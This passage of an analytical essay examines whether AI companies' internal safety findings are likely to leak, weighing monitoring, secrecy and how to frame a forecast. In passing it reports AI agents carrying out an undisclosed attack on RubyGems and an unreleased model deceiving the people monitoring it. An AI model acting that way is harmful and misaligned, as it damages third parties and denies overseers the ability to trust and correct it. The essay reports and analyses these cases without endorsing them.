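Monitoring deters leaks mainly by making staff afraid of being caught. Software like the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has reportedly used to find leakers can trace a copied memo much more easily than a conversation about what someone remembers. Monitoring should therefore reduce leaks of evidence more than it reduces warnings, which would widen the gap between the two columns above. Staff who think their employer is watching them may also stop writing down their worries, leaving less to leak or subpoena.

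Both methods have a drawback for the company, because people who can't see each other's results may miss a pattern that would be obvious if they combined them. The RubyGems attack might be an example. In the blog post *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) gives two possible explanations for why OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and said nothing. If the first is right, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack, so no employee could have leaked it.

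OpenAI has argued that secrecy lets colleagues be open with each other. When it dismissed the three researchers, a spokesperson told CBS News that safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust, and that collaboration is impossible without it. This is a fair point, because a company that expects every worrying result to reach a newspaper will show such results to fewer safety researchers. A leak today could then make the next finding less likely to come out or to reach someone who could fix the problem.

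### What a forecast would have to specify

*AI 2027* describes a leak in October 2027 as part of a story, but gives no probability for it. Grimes's numbers are closer to a forecast, but they concern a different kind of secret. A useful forecast about AI companies would need a narrow question. For example, before the end of 2027, will a news organisation publish, without the company's permission, records of an internal test in which an unreleased model deceived the people monitoring it? If the question were only whether insiders will "reveal" such behaviour, the answer would already be yes, because Axios's sources described it in November.

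The forecaster also has to specify whether she means one particular finding or any finding. Suppose AI companies produce 20 alarming findings a year, each known to 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of getting out with convincing evidence, as calculated above. If the findings are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one gets out this way, but on average 19 of the 20 would not.
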